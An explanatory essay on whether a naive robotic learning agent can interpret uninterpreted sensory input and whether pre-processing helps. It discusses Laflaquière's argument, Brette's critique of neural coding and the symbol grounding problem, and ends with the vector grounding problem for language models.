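# Whether a naive learning agent can interpret raw sensory input, and whether pre-processing helps

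## The claim and the agent it describes

In robotics and machine learning, a naive agent is a learner that has sensors, motors and a learning procedure, but no prior knowledge of what its signals mean, of its own body or of the world. At any moment it receives a sensory input, which is a list of numbers from its sensors. Researchers in developmental robotics, which draws on child development for ideas about how machines might acquire skills, ask whether such an agent can interpret its input and whether transforming the input first would help. Philosophers call a closely related question the symbol grounding problem.

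Four roboticists, Alban Laflaquière, Nikolas Hemion, Michael Garcia Ortiz and Jean-Christophe Baillie, argue that a naive agent cannot interpret any sensory input, and that pre-processing does not help because it only replaces one uninterpretable code with another, usually smaller one. A code here is any set of values that is regularly related to the sensory input, such as a compressed version of it.

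Their paper, *Grounding Perception*, went online as a preprint in October 2018 but dates from 2015. Laflaquière (2018), in *Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies*, cites it as a contribution to the 2015 International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS). According to IROS's *Workshops and Tutorials Proceedings* (2015), that conference ran in Hamburg from 28 September to 2 October. RISC's *Grounding Perception* (2015), an entry in a French research calendar, lists a talk with the same title and summary on 9 November. The order matters a little because Laflaquière restated the argument several times between 2016 and 2018, and those restatements are revisions and elaborations of the paper, not drafts of it.

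### Robots with borrowed concepts

The argument grows out of a complaint that a robot's designers usually decide what there is for it to perceive. They write the model of an object, choose the features that an algorithm should extract from an image, and define what counts as an obstacle. Such a robot works as long as its body and its job stay roughly as the designers imagined them. If it is given a different camera or a new task, the concepts may no longer apply, and the robot cannot revise them because it had no part in forming them.

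In *Autonomous Grounding of Visual Field Experience through Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière (2016) calls such definitions too rigid for unforeseen conditions. He also worries that engineers' intuitions about how animals perceive might be wrong. He accepts hand-design for well-defined processes such as factory work, but for other settings he wants a "plug-and-play" robot that could receive an unfamiliar sensor and work out for itself how to perceive with it. The naive agent is the starting point for such a robot once the designers' knowledge is removed.

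### What the agent has and what it lacks

Laflaquière and Hemion (2015), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, give the naive agent motors, sensors and some medium for processing data, but no knowledge of itself or the world. It does not know what any sensor measures, which sensors are next to each other, what a motor command does, or that there is a world outside. David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers had set a robot much the same problem in the 1990s. Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018), in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, use "agent" broadly to mean anything that produces actions, and theirs moves its sensor at random, with no goal.

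One equation describes the situation:

S = φ_E(M)

M is the motor state, the settings of all the motors at one moment. S is the sensory state, the list of numbers that the sensors return. E is the state of the environment, and φ is the law that determines which sensory state follows from which motor state in that environment. The agent has access to M and S, but not to E or φ. The law φ covers the physics of the sensors, the order of their wiring, the geometry of the body, and the way the surroundings reflect light. Countless combinations of world and body could produce the same S, and at the start the agent cannot tell them apart.

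Laflaquière (2018), in *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features*, simulates an eye of 25 light-sensitive cells, each of which responds to brightness by its own fixed rule. Suppose there are only three cells, and brightness e runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first cell returns 2e + 1, the second 3 − 4e, and the third e². An even grey surface, with e = 0.5 everywhere, then produces the input (2, 1, 0.25). The input (1, 1, 1) has three equal values, but it comes from a scene that is black at the first cell, mid-grey at the second and white at the third. Somebody who knows the three rules can undo them and recover the scene. The agent does not know the rules, so it cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the surface is even.

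Laflaquière compares the agent's input to static snow on a screen, "furthermore not necessarily encoding an image". The second half of the comparison is more important, because a person who looks at a scrambled television picture still knows that it is a picture, that neighbouring dots belong together and that it has a top and a bottom. The naive agent cannot assume that its numbers come from light, since they could just as well be measurements of pressure on a skin. To hold his simulated agent to this standard, Laflaquière gives every pixel its own random response to brightness and then shuffles the order of the pixels within each small region of the artificial retina.

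The agent is not quite a blank slate, as Laflaquière and Hemion admit. An agent with no drives would neither move nor process anything, so they build in a tendency to explore, in their case by moving at random, and a tendency to predict what comes next. They also assume that the world changes slowly compared with the agent's own movements. In his work on the visual field, Laflaquière sorts the pixels into groups of near neighbours before learning begins, which already gives the agent some information about its sensor.

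An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learner that makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the rule "add two" but also infinitely many other rules, so a learner that continues with 8 does so because of its bias. Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, apply the same filters at every position in an image, which assumes that a feature looks the same wherever it appears. Laflaquière objects that this assumption is false for the human retina, which encodes the same feature differently at its centre and at its edge.

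No learner can generalise without some bias, so "no prior knowledge" has to mean no knowledge of what the signals stand for, rather than no assumptions at all. The distinction is not sharp, because a bias that happens to suit the world partly substitutes for knowledge of it. A critic can fairly ask how much of this bias an agent may have before it stops being naive.

### Pre-processing

Sensory pre-processing is any transformation of the sensory input, fixed or learned, that takes place before the agent uses it. The authors cite two examples, which together cover most of the range. Yoshua Bengio's 2009 survey of deep architectures covers networks that learn successive layers of features from data. David Lowe's 2004 paper presents features designed by hand. Its algorithm finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each in a way that still works when the object appears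 at another size or angle. The complaint therefore applies to both learned and hand-designed features, not just to poorly chosen ones.

Much pre-processing is dimensionality reduction, which describes the input with fewer numbers while keeping much of its variation or structure. A camera image may have ten thousand brightness values, but neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so a few dozen well-chosen numbers can often preserve most of what distinguishes one image from another. An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained network assigns to an input. The network usually assigns nearby vectors to inputs it has learned to treat as similar.

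Neither of these is a label, which is a name or class given to an input by someone who already knows what it shows, such as the tag "cat" on a photograph. That knowledge comes from outside the data, and the naive agent has nobody to supply it.

Laflaquière concedes that a learner can make some progress without labels, since statistical analysis of images from the internet can yield features specific to cats and to faces. But he argues that a human still has to look at the feature and recognise the cat. He made a related point earlier with the image of snow, saying that when an algorithm re-encodes the input according to its statistics, the agent gets a "new (hopefully smaller)" picture of static. As evidence, he mentions the final, supervised stage of deep object recognition, which uses labels, and cites the network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012.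 That network is a poor example because labels shaped every layer, not only the last, but his point about the unlabelled cat feature does not depend on it.

The same researchers constantly use pre-processing. To limit computation, Le Hir and colleagues first sort their agent's inputs into 250 groups with k-means, an algorithm that gathers data points around a fixed number of typical examples. Laflaquière and Hemion discard all low-contrast inputs and state that this arbitrary filter serves only to reduce the computation their simulation needs. These researchers accept that a smaller code takes less memory to store and less computation to learn from, but they deny that the agent understands it any better than raw input.

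### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows.

1. The naive agent has no prior knowledge, labels or categories.
2. An agent can interpret an input only through something of that kind.
3. So the naive agent cannot interpret its input.
4. Pre-processing only maps the input to another code.
5. Nothing in that mapping tells the agent what the code stands for.
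6. So the naive agent cannot interpret the new code either.

A category, in this argument, is a grouping of inputs that the agent treats as alike for some purpose.

The equation gives the second half of the argument a good deal of support. Call the pre-processing T and the new code C. Then C = T(S) = T(φ_E(M)). The agent may know T perfectly, since it can run T on any input it likes. But it does not know φ_E, and if it does not know φ_E it does not know what happens when T follows φ_E either. It has exchanged one unknown law for another. (The exception is a T that returns the same number whatever the input. The agent would then know the whole law, and the code would be worthless.)

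This is convincing if the transformation T is fixed in advance, but less so if the agent learns T from its own input, because T then depends partly on the data. A compression that works well on one world's images may work badly on another's, so a learned T carries some trace of the world it came from. The agent might be able to learn something from that trace, but premise 5 simply rules this out.

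The other doubtful step is premise 2, that interpretation requires prior knowledge, labels or categories. If these must be in place from the start, a naive agent can never interpret anything, and the authors plainly do not believe that. They propose, following the sensorimotor contingencies theory of the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë, that to perceive is to categorise sensory inputs by how action can transform them. In Laflaquière's example, an edge is what leaves the input unchanged when the eye moves along it and changes it when the eye moves in any other direction. His simulated agents pick up regularities of this sort by moving at random. So an agent can acquire categories, and the dispute is over what it can acquire them from.

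### Two meanings of "cannot interpret"

The claim can mean that a naive agent cannot interpret its input before it has learned anything. At that point, the agent has a single S and nothing to compare it with. Hardly anyone would disagree, since this follows almost directly from the definition of "naive". Pre-processing does not help at that point either, but nobody who builds learning systems expects it to.

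The claim can also mean that the agent could not interpret any of its input after any amount of learning from the inputs alone. The agent is then a passive learner, which receives data but does not choose or know the actions that produced them. It may collect a billion sensory states but never sees the M that went with each one. Read this way, the claim is a substantial one about learning, and it could turn out to be false. It also counts against the large part of machine learning that tries to extract useful structure from unlabelled recordings.

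Laflaquière writes of making "initially" uninterpreted input useful, which fits the modest reading of the claim, but in the same passage he holds that the input remains uninterpreted after statistical methods have re-encoded it, which fits the stronger one. By 2018 he had adopted the stronger reading. He maintains that a system needs built-in prior knowledge to estimate semantic content from static inputs. In his view, it must know how each sensor responds to light to detect an even surface, and it must also know the layout of the sensors to detect an edge. A passive learner might discover that edges and even surfaces are common, but it could not make explicit what is special about either.

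Laflaquière's most direct defence of the strong reading concerns how an agent learns which inputs from different parts of a retina encode the same visual feature. He holds that a naive agent can discover this only by moving its sensor. One of his reasons is that these inputs need not share statistical properties or lie close to one another in the space of possible inputs. That is true, but it shows only that passive learning may fail, not that it must, because the inputs may still be statistically similar in the world the agent inhabits.

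His other reason is that an agent that had somehow learned the correspondence passively would not know how to use it, for instance to bring a feature to the centre of its view. This may well be right, but an agent might find a regularity without being able to use it. Whether that agent would have interpreted its input depends on how we define interpretation.

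## What it means for an agent to interpret a signal

Researchers use "interpret" for at least four abilities: telling one input from another, grouping inputs in a way that serves some purpose, predicting and steering what the agent will sense next, and having internal states that are about something outside the agent. A naive agent could have some of these abilities and lack others, so how strong the argument is depends on which ability it concerns.

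### A thermometer with no scale

In *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette imagines a liquid thermometer with no marks on the glass. Suppose an agent's only sensory input is the height of the liquid.

Telling inputs apart is easy for an agent that can store one number and compare it with the next. It will register that 4 cm of liquid in a thermometer differs from 7 cm, even if the thermometer has no scale. If a room has four equally likely temperatures, each with its own height of liquid, somebody who has not looked at the thermometer is uncertain by log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the height carries both bits with or without marks on the glass. Brette uses this as a warning about Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. By Shannon's measure, an unmarked thermometer is as informative as a marked one, yet a person who does not know how height depends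 on temperature learns almost nothing about the weather from it.

Grouping inputs usefully is harder. Over a winter, the liquid may spend most of its time near two heights because the heating is either on or off, and an agent could sort its readings into two groups on that basis. Someone protecting seedlings from frost needs the boundary at a different height from someone waiting for bread dough to rise, and the readings alone don't show which boundary to use. A naive agent can form groups, but it has no reason to prefer one grouping to another until it has a use for them.

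To predict the column's height, the agent must keep a record of past heights. It may learn that a column that has risen for a minute usually keeps rising. If one of its motors turns the knob of a heater, it may also learn that a certain command raises the liquid, and then it can hold the column at 6 cm. It can do both without knowing that the liquid has anything to do with warmth. A naive agent can do neither when first switched on, but it can learn to. A passive learner could learn to predict the column's height but not to control it.

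Being about something is a separate property, which philosophers call intentionality. One common test for it is whether the agent can be wrong. Suppose somebody puts a warm hand round the bulb in a cold room, so the liquid climbs and the agent turns the heater down. The agent has made a mistake if its internal state was about the temperature of the room, but not if the state was only about the height of the liquid, since the liquid really is that high. So far, nothing in the agent's history determines which description is correct.

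Brette argues that an agent cannot use an unmarked thermometer even to tell which of two days was hotter unless it knows that the liquid rises with warmth. He is right that an agent could not assume a signal rises with temperature, because many electronic thermometers contain a component whose resistance falls as it warms up.

Painting the scale back on would be a form of pre-processing, since it turns 6 cm into, say, 20 degrees, and it helps somebody who already understands degrees. A temperature in Fahrenheit means nothing to Brette, who is European. He understands Celsius because he can connect it with events such as water freezing and boiling, and he suggests that a body similarly makes sense of its temperature-sensitive neurons by connecting their activity with sweating and other effects of heat. An agent without such connections would just exchange one number for another. If interpreting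 means having states that are about temperature, the claim that pre-processing does not help is correct in this case.

Laflaquière and his co-authors, however, usually think of interpretation in terms of prediction and steering. *Grounding Perception* distinguishes an agent that reacts to its environment from one that perceives it. A thermostat reacts, because its temperature reading switches the heater directly. An agent perceives if it chooses commands by predicting their effects.

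In one of their simulations, an agent turns a distance sensor in front of a wall that occasionally moves. The agent groups states by which tend to follow which, and ends up with a separate group for each of 15 wall positions. When the wall moves, the agent passes from one group to another, a change that its own commands do not control. The agent has no concept of a wall, but they describe it as interpreting the change in the sense that it can place the change in a predictive model. Laflaquière also treats making "sense and use" of the data as a single problem.

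### The view from outside and from inside

The case for saying that a signal means nothing to the system that receives it depends on who else can see the stimulus. Choe, Yang and Eng (2007), in *Autonomous Learning of the Semantics of Internal Sensory States*, describe the relation between stimulus and signal with one equation:

s = f(I)

A sensory filter f turns a stimulus I into an internal state s. In the simulation, I is the small patch of an image that the agent is looking at. The filter compares the patch with a set of striped templates, each tilted at a different angle, and s is the number of the template that fits best. With eight templates, a line at 45 degrees gives s = 3.

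An experimenter who records s with an electrode while watching I will notice, after enough trials, that 3 goes with diagonal lines. Neuroscientists do much the same when they reconstruct a stimulus from spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. But a later stage of the brain receives only the 3. According to Choe and colleagues, it could find out what the 3 stands for either by looking at I directly and matching it with s, or by knowing beforehand how f works. It can do neither, so they conclude that it is impossible to understand what s represents from s alone.

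The state s alone does not determine which stimulus I produced it. Let g be any rule that swaps stimuli one for one, such as exchanging diagonal lines with horizontal ones. Suppose that in a second world the stimulus is g(I) instead of I, and a second brain has a filter f′ that undoes the swap and then applies f. The second brain's state is f′(g(I)) = f(I) = s, so it is in the same state when looking at a horizontal line as the first brain is when looking at a diagonal one. The same holds for a lifetime of stimuli, so even a complete record of s cannot rule out the second world. The record might still make that world less plausible if the agent had reason to expect some kinds of world more than others. The argument of Choe and colleagues does not rule this out.

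Their filter, modelled on neurons in the early visual system, is itself a kind of pre-processing. Its output is much tidier than raw pixels, but the later stage is no better able to determine what it represents. They agree with Laflaquière on this point and on the remedy, which is movement.

### Codes that borrow their meaning

Brette (2018) turned the difference between the two observers into a general criticism of neuroscience. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* objects to the habit of saying that neurons "encode" features of the world. One of its main arguments is that a neural code carries information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2019 with 27 commentaries.

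Suppose that experimenters show an animal bars at various angles and find a neuron that fires ten times a second when the bar is horizontal. They say that the neuron codes for horizontal, but this interpretation relies on their own concept of a horizontal bar and on their knowledge that every stimulus was a bar at the same contrast. A tilted bar at higher contrast might produce the same ten spikes. The rest of the brain receives the spikes without the experimenters' knowledge, so it cannot work out the stimulus from them as the experimenters can.

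Brette adds in his blog post that nothing available to the neuron could show the statement "ten spikes a second means horizontal" to be false. If "horizontal" refers to something outside the neuron, the neuron has no way to check the statement. If it means whatever makes the neuron fire ten times a second, the statement is true by definition.

The comparison with a communication channel fails for a related reason. Two telegraph operators agree on Morse code before they start, and the receiver understands the language of the message. There is no such prior agreement between the world and the brain. The code may also change, because many sensory neurons adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus continues. Some neuroscientists regard adaptation as a way of transmitting more information. Brette (2019) objects in *Neural coding*, his reply to the commentaries, that it does so only for a receiver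 who knows how the code has changed. He accepts talk of codes for the optic nerve, because it is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain and questions about noise and capacity make sense there, but he rejects coding as an explanation of perception.

Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher at Lehigh University, had been making a more basic objection for decades. In a 1996 book with the computer scientist Loren Terveen, he argued that encodings cannot be the basic form of representation because they only stand in for other representations. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S. The dots are useful because they can be sent down a wire, but they get their content from the letter, which the operator already understands.

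We can define one code in terms of a second, and the second in terms of a third, but the chain has to stop somewhere, and no further code is left to define the last one. It is empty to say that the last code stands for whatever it stands for, and circular to say that an interpreter gives it a meaning, since the interpreter must already be able to represent the thing in question, which is the ability we wanted to explain. Mirski and Bickhard (2019), in *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, make the same objection to any model of cognition that relies on encodings, in neuroscience or elsewhere. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem also concerns where such a chain could end.

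An embedding of a camera image stands for the image, so it can get from the image whatever content the image has for the agent. If the image has none, the embedding gets none from it, however good the embedding is and however many layers the network has. This argument supports the claim about pre-processing better than the argument in *Grounding Perception* does.

But the argument covers only content that a state gets by standing in for something else. Bickhard thinks a state can also represent by anticipating how an interaction with the world will go, and that it can be wrong because the interaction may go differently. If he is right, a naive agent can acquire representations, and an encoding could then get its content from them.

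### Meaning through use

Several of Brette's critics accept that experimenters read too much into neurons but deny that this rules out neural codes altogether. Cao and Rathkopf (2019), in *Modest and immodest neural codes*, argue that his objections apply only to "immodest" codes, which neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study. A modest code is one that neurons could learn themselves. Smortchkova and Birch (2019), in *From the "coding metaphor" to a theory of representation*, propose replacing casual talk of coding with explicit, demanding conditions that a neural state must meet to count as a representation.

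The most developed set of conditions of this kind comes from a group of philosophers and neuroscientists. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that a neural response represents some feature of the world under four headings:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. The unmarked thermometer scores a perfect 1, since its height removes 2 bits out of 2.
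- **Specificity** is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains.
- **Invariance** is high if other features make no difference to the response once the feature of interest is held constant.
- **Functionality** means that later processes actually use the information in the response.

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance describe statistical relations that an outside observer could measure, whereas functionality is causal. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Activity in one brain area depends on how ripe the apple is and influences the decision. Some of this activity spills over into a neighbouring area that has no part in the decision. An experimenter could estimate ripeness from either area, and even predict whether the person will eat, but only the first area is functional as a representation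 of ripeness.

Researchers have to interfere with such areas to tell them apart. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments on an area of the visual cortex called MT, whose neurons each respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction. When Daniel Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons tuned to one direction, monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction. Damage to MT impairs motion perception.

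Brette describes a case in which researchers thought for decades that certain neurons in the brainstem encoded the difference in loudness between the two ears, which animals use to locate sounds, because the neurons' firing rates varied with it. In 2018 Tom Franken and colleagues found that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells and had missed the neurons that pass signals on to other areas. Brette blames the coding metaphor for the error, but it supports his critics equally well, because requiring evidence that the brain uses the signal would have exposed it.

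When other commentators defended neural codes with stimulation experiments in 2019, Brette replied that nobody doubts that neural activity has effects. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an effect proves that a code exists, but it doesn't address the suggestion that a state's effects help to fix what it represents. On that suggestion, activity in MT represents upward motion partly because later processes respond to it in ways that suit upward motion, and no part of the brain has to recognise what the activity means.

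How an agent uses an internal state does not always settle what the state is about. Pohl and colleagues note that if ripe apples are always red, researchers may mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness, and they recommend testing with apples that stay green when ripe. Someone who has only lived among apples that are red when ripe cannot run this test. A brain state that makes this person eat red apples also makes them eat ripe ones, so its use is consistent with it being about either colour or ripeness.

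One way to choose between them, proposed by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is to look at history. Roughly, a state is about whatever explains why using it has helped in the past. Here that would be ripeness, since ripe apples are better food. This approach only works for an agent for which things can go well or badly. The agent that holds the liquid at 6 cm for no particular reason uses its input, but there may be no fact about whether its state concerns the temperature or the height of the liquid. If its circuits failed in the cold, holding the liquid at that height would matter because it kept the agent warm, and turning down the heater when somebody warmed the bulb would be a real mistake. The randomly moving agents in Laflaquière's simulations have little at stake beyond the success of their predictions.

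### Is anybody reading the code?

Imagining a spectator inside an agent's head doesn't explain how the agent interprets a signal, because the spectator would have to interpret the signal too, and so would need a spectator of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this picture of the mind the "Cartesian theater". Laflaquière's comparison of sensory input to static on a screen naturally suggests someone watching the screen, and Choe and colleagues even ask the reader to imagine sitting inside the agent, cut off from the world.

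Brette thinks that some of his critics reintroduce an observer. A group led by Lee de-Wit suggested that neuroscientists should ask what the brain itself can decode from neural activity, instead of what an experimenter can. Brette replies that the brain does not literally turn its activity back into descriptions of stimuli. Sidney Lehky and Anne Sereno proposed looking at relations among the responses of many neurons. He replies that the responses have those relations without representing them, and that only an observer would notice them. This would be correct if the relations affected nothing in the brain. But if a later stage treats similar responses alike, the relations affect what the brain does without anyone having to notice them.

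A general way to remove the spectator is to divide its work. *Codes, Functions, and Causes* (Barack and Jaegle, 2019), which is mainly about Brette's views on causation, describes the method. A theorist breaks a psychological ability into simpler parts and keeps dividing those until the parts have no psychological properties left. A heart helps an animal survive without understanding survival, and a group of neurons can likewise help an animal recognise an apple without recognising anything itself. Barack and Jaegle concede that somebody still has to determine what the messages between the parts are about, so the method does not supply a theory of content.

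Brette's own position is close to this. He holds that spikes act on other neurons and that no neuron observes them. One of his examples is the stretch reflex. When a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. We can explain the reflex without supposing that anything reads the amount of stretch. Much of his remaining disagreement with his critics is about whether to call such activity a code.

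If "uninterpretable to the agent" meant that a reader inside the agent could not understand the code, the argument would prove too much, because the remedy in *Grounding Perception* would fail along with pre-processing. Labels would not help such a reader, since a network in training receives only a code for each class. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the class "tabby cat" is usually numbered 281. Motor commands would not help either, since a naive agent does not know what its commands do. They would only add a second list of meaningless numbers to the first, and a prediction would be a third.

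*Grounding Perception* holds that an input matters to the agent only through the transformations it makes possible. This standard is based on use, and it neither requires nor fits with a reader of the signal. An untrained agent does not yet have a use for one input rather than another, and pre-processing alone does not give it one.

Pre-processing may still make a difference, because one code may be much easier to learn to use than another. Pohl and colleagues note that a sophisticated model can work out an object's category from activity in early visual areas. Later areas cannot contain more information about the category than they receive from earlier ones. But neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a later area, respond much more specifically to the category and are less affected by the object's orientation. A simple mechanism can therefore use their activity, whereas using the earlier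 signals would require a complicated one. Both codes are equally meaningless to an agent that has learned nothing, but it may need far less experience to learn to use the later one.

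## The symbol grounding problem and its version for learned vectors

A chain of codes that stand for other codes has to end in something that is not a code. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad proposed that for language, the chain ends in the senses. A naive agent already has senses, and the mechanism Harnad describes is a form of pre-processing, so his solution appears to contradict the claim in *Grounding Perception*.

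### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad, a cognitive scientist, criticised the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. In this theory, a symbol is a token with an arbitrary shape, such as a mark on paper or a hole in a tape. Tokens are combined by explicit rules that depend only on their shapes. A person can read the resulting combination as a statement about horses or numbers. Harnad asked how it could mean anything to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

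Suppose you want to learn Chinese as a second language and have only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. You look up one string of characters and find more characters, which you look up in turn, without end. Harnad calls this difficult. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages in much the same position, but they already spoke a language and knew a good deal about the world. Now suppose you have to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your first language. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and it is closer to the task of a computer that has only symbols.

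Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that symbols get their meaning once somebody connects them to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right connections is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition.

### Icons, detectors and names

Harnad's account starts from two abilities. Discrimination is judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Identification is giving the same response, such as the name "horse", to every member of a class.

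To discriminate between inputs, a system needs only what Harnad calls iconic representations, which are internal copies of the pattern an object casts on the sense organs. To compare two horses, the system lays one copy over the other and registers how much they differ.

Copies are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A horse seen from behind may match a donkey seen from behind better than it matches a horse seen from the side. The system therefore has to filter each copy down to the invariant features, those that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the result a categorical representation. He supposes that some filters are innate but that animals learn most of them. He suggests that a neural network could learn a filter from copies paired with feedback that gives the right names.

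The name is then an elementary symbol. Its shape is still arbitrary, but the filter connects it to horses, and new symbols can be grounded by combining old ones. Someone who can identify horses and stripes and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

Good filters do not guarantee this last step. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, examined an agent that follows commands in a simple grid world. The agent interpreted its six basic symbols accurately but failed on a combination the experimenters had withheld. It would have succeeded if it had combined its own interpretations by the expected rule.

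### The naive agent starts where Harnad's explanation ends

Harnad starts with symbols and looks for a link to the senses, whereas the naive agent starts with sensory input. In the equation S = φ_E(M), the environment E helps to determine that input, so the agent has a causal link to the world from the start, which a dictionary lacks. But the agent has no way of telling what in the world its input is linked to.

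Harnad sees no difficulty at this level, because the connection between an object and its copy is purely causal. But he assumes that the copy preserves the shape of the stimulus, and a naive agent cannot rely on that. The three-celled eye described earlier returns 2e + 1, 3 − 4e and e² for brightness e. When a surface changes from black to mid-grey, the first number changes by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 0.25. If the agent measured mismatch number by number, the same change in the scene would count eight times as much at the second cell as at the third. The agent could still tell the inputs apart, but its measure of how much they differ would depend partly on its own wiring.

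Harnad's solution conflicts more sharply with the view of Laflaquière and his co-authors in its use of filters. This filtering is sensory pre-processing and usually reduces dimensionality too, so Harnad's solution relies on a step that they say does not help.

Harnad agrees that filters do not produce meaning by themselves, so part of the conflict is only apparent. He writes that a copy of an object does not mean that object any more than a camera's image does, and he calls a set of named categories "an inert taxonomy". For him, meaning requires a system that combines the names into propositions and can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. If a naive agent's filters returned code 17 for horses and code 42 for stripes, the agent would not yet have interpreted anything by Harnad's standard either.

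The rest of the conflict depends on where the filters come from. An agent with innate horse detectors has prior knowledge from evolution, so it is not naive. An agent that learns from feedback giving the names has labels, which the first premise of the argument in *Grounding Perception* excludes. Harnad's theory is compatible with the claim that pre-processing alone does not help a naive agent, because his learner always has innate detectors or labels as well.

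Feedback does not have to consist of names, though. Suppose an animal eats two kinds of berry, one of which makes it ill. Without being told which is which, the animal can learn from its illnesses a filter that separates the two. Even if illness is just one more uninterpreted signal, as Laflaquière could object, the animal does not have to interpret it, provided that illness automatically makes it less likely to eat the same thing again. The filter is useful to the animal because the consequences of eating determine which distinctions the filter keeps. In an agent for which nothing can go well or badly, the same filter would only compress the input.

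### No meanings built in and none supplied

Fifteen years after Harnad's paper, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed a test that rules out both innate detectors and a teacher's feedback. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, they call it the zero semantical commitment condition. An artificial agent must ground its own symbols without pre-installed meanings or meanings supplied by someone outside who already has them. It may have sensors, motors, algorithms and other resources, as long as these are not semantic.

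They apply the condition to eight proposals, including Harnad's, and reject all of them. Against Harnad, they imagine a robot with a camera that is supposed to learn the category "quadruped animal". If its network learns from chosen examples with feedback, a person has provided the category. If the network learns without labels, they argue, it still needs built-in biases and feature detectors to reach the desired output, and a person has to check whether the structure it finds makes sense.

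Most of the other proposals fail in similar ways. Ron Sun's system CLARION learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, but its programmer sets the rewards. Sun also suggested that agents could evolve the abilities they need, but Taddeo and Floridi reply that the programmer would write the fitness function. Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn had eight simulated agents learn words from a ninth that knew the whole vocabulary from the start. A trainer can teach Kismet, a robot head built at MIT, to ask for a green object by saying "green", but Taddeo and Floridi consider this little different from uploading a table of words and their meanings.

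Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen studied an agent whose situation is closest to the naive agent's. Their agent records its distance from an object at regular intervals, say 2,000 mm and then 2,015 mm, without knowing that it is moving away. It groups similar records without labels, and each group gets its meaning from what it lets the agent predict. The method produced six typical patterns, including "chase", "contact" and "escape", from 100 simulated encounters between agents that pursued or avoided one another.

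Taddeo and Floridi object that the coordinate system, with time on one axis and distance on the other, is a semantic framework that the programmer supplied. This is their least convincing verdict. An agent can store numbers in the order they arrive and compare the lists without knowing that the numbers are distances, and the condition explicitly permits computational resources. The researchers supplied the English words for the groups, but the agent's predictions do not depend on those words.

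In a footnote, Taddeo and Floridi extend the criticism to Jean-Christophe Baillie, later a co-author of *Grounding Perception*, who proposed in 2004 that two robots could ground symbols by interacting. They write that his approach has the same problems as Paul Vogt's guessing game, in which one robot names an object and another tries to find it. The game can give two robots a shared vocabulary, but only if their symbols already mean something to each of them.

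The later remedy in *Grounding Perception* would probably also fail the test. Laflaquière's agents have built-in tendencies to explore and predict, and the researchers, not the agents, established that one agent's groups corresponded to the positions of a wall.

This suggests that the condition is too strict for any learner. Every learner needs some bias, and newborn animals have a lot of it. Taddeo and Floridi themselves note that a child learning to speak has an innate predisposition for language, an existing language to learn and a community of competent speakers. Some of this help is innate and some is external, yet nobody concludes that "green" means nothing to the child.

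Taddeo and Floridi answer that someone still has to explain where the inherited abilities and the existing language came from. That is reasonable if the condition applies to explanations, as Quigley and Maynard understand it, so that an account of how meaning arises must not assume the meaning it is supposed to explain. Such an account could include natural selection, because natural selection works without anyone understanding anything.

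The condition is much less reasonable as a test of whether a particular agent's states mean something. A breeder may select bloodhounds for their ability to follow a scent, but the dogs' response to the scent is still their own. In their own test, Quigley and Maynard count whatever a system has learned as belonging to it, even if the examples or rewards came from outside, and distinguish this from parts that a designer wrote or copied from another system.

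Taddeo and Floridi's condition gives little support to the claim about pre-processing. If every learner fails the condition, including those that learn by acting, then failing it doesn't show that pre-processing is worse than the alternatives.

### From symbols to vectors

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière revived Harnad's question for large language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. These models turn words into embeddings and compute with them. Embeddings are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But vectors that connect only to other vectors are as cut off from the world as the entries in the dictionary.

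Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the symbol grounding problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. It taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to answer them itself. Even if its answers are good enough to fool the islanders, it doesn't know that the word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

Researchers use "grounding" to mean several things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, using the internal state that goes with the word "dog" as their example.

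| Kind of grounding | What the state for "dog" connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | The states for other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, once the two have reached a common understanding |
| Epistemic | A store of knowledge, such as a database of facts about dogs |

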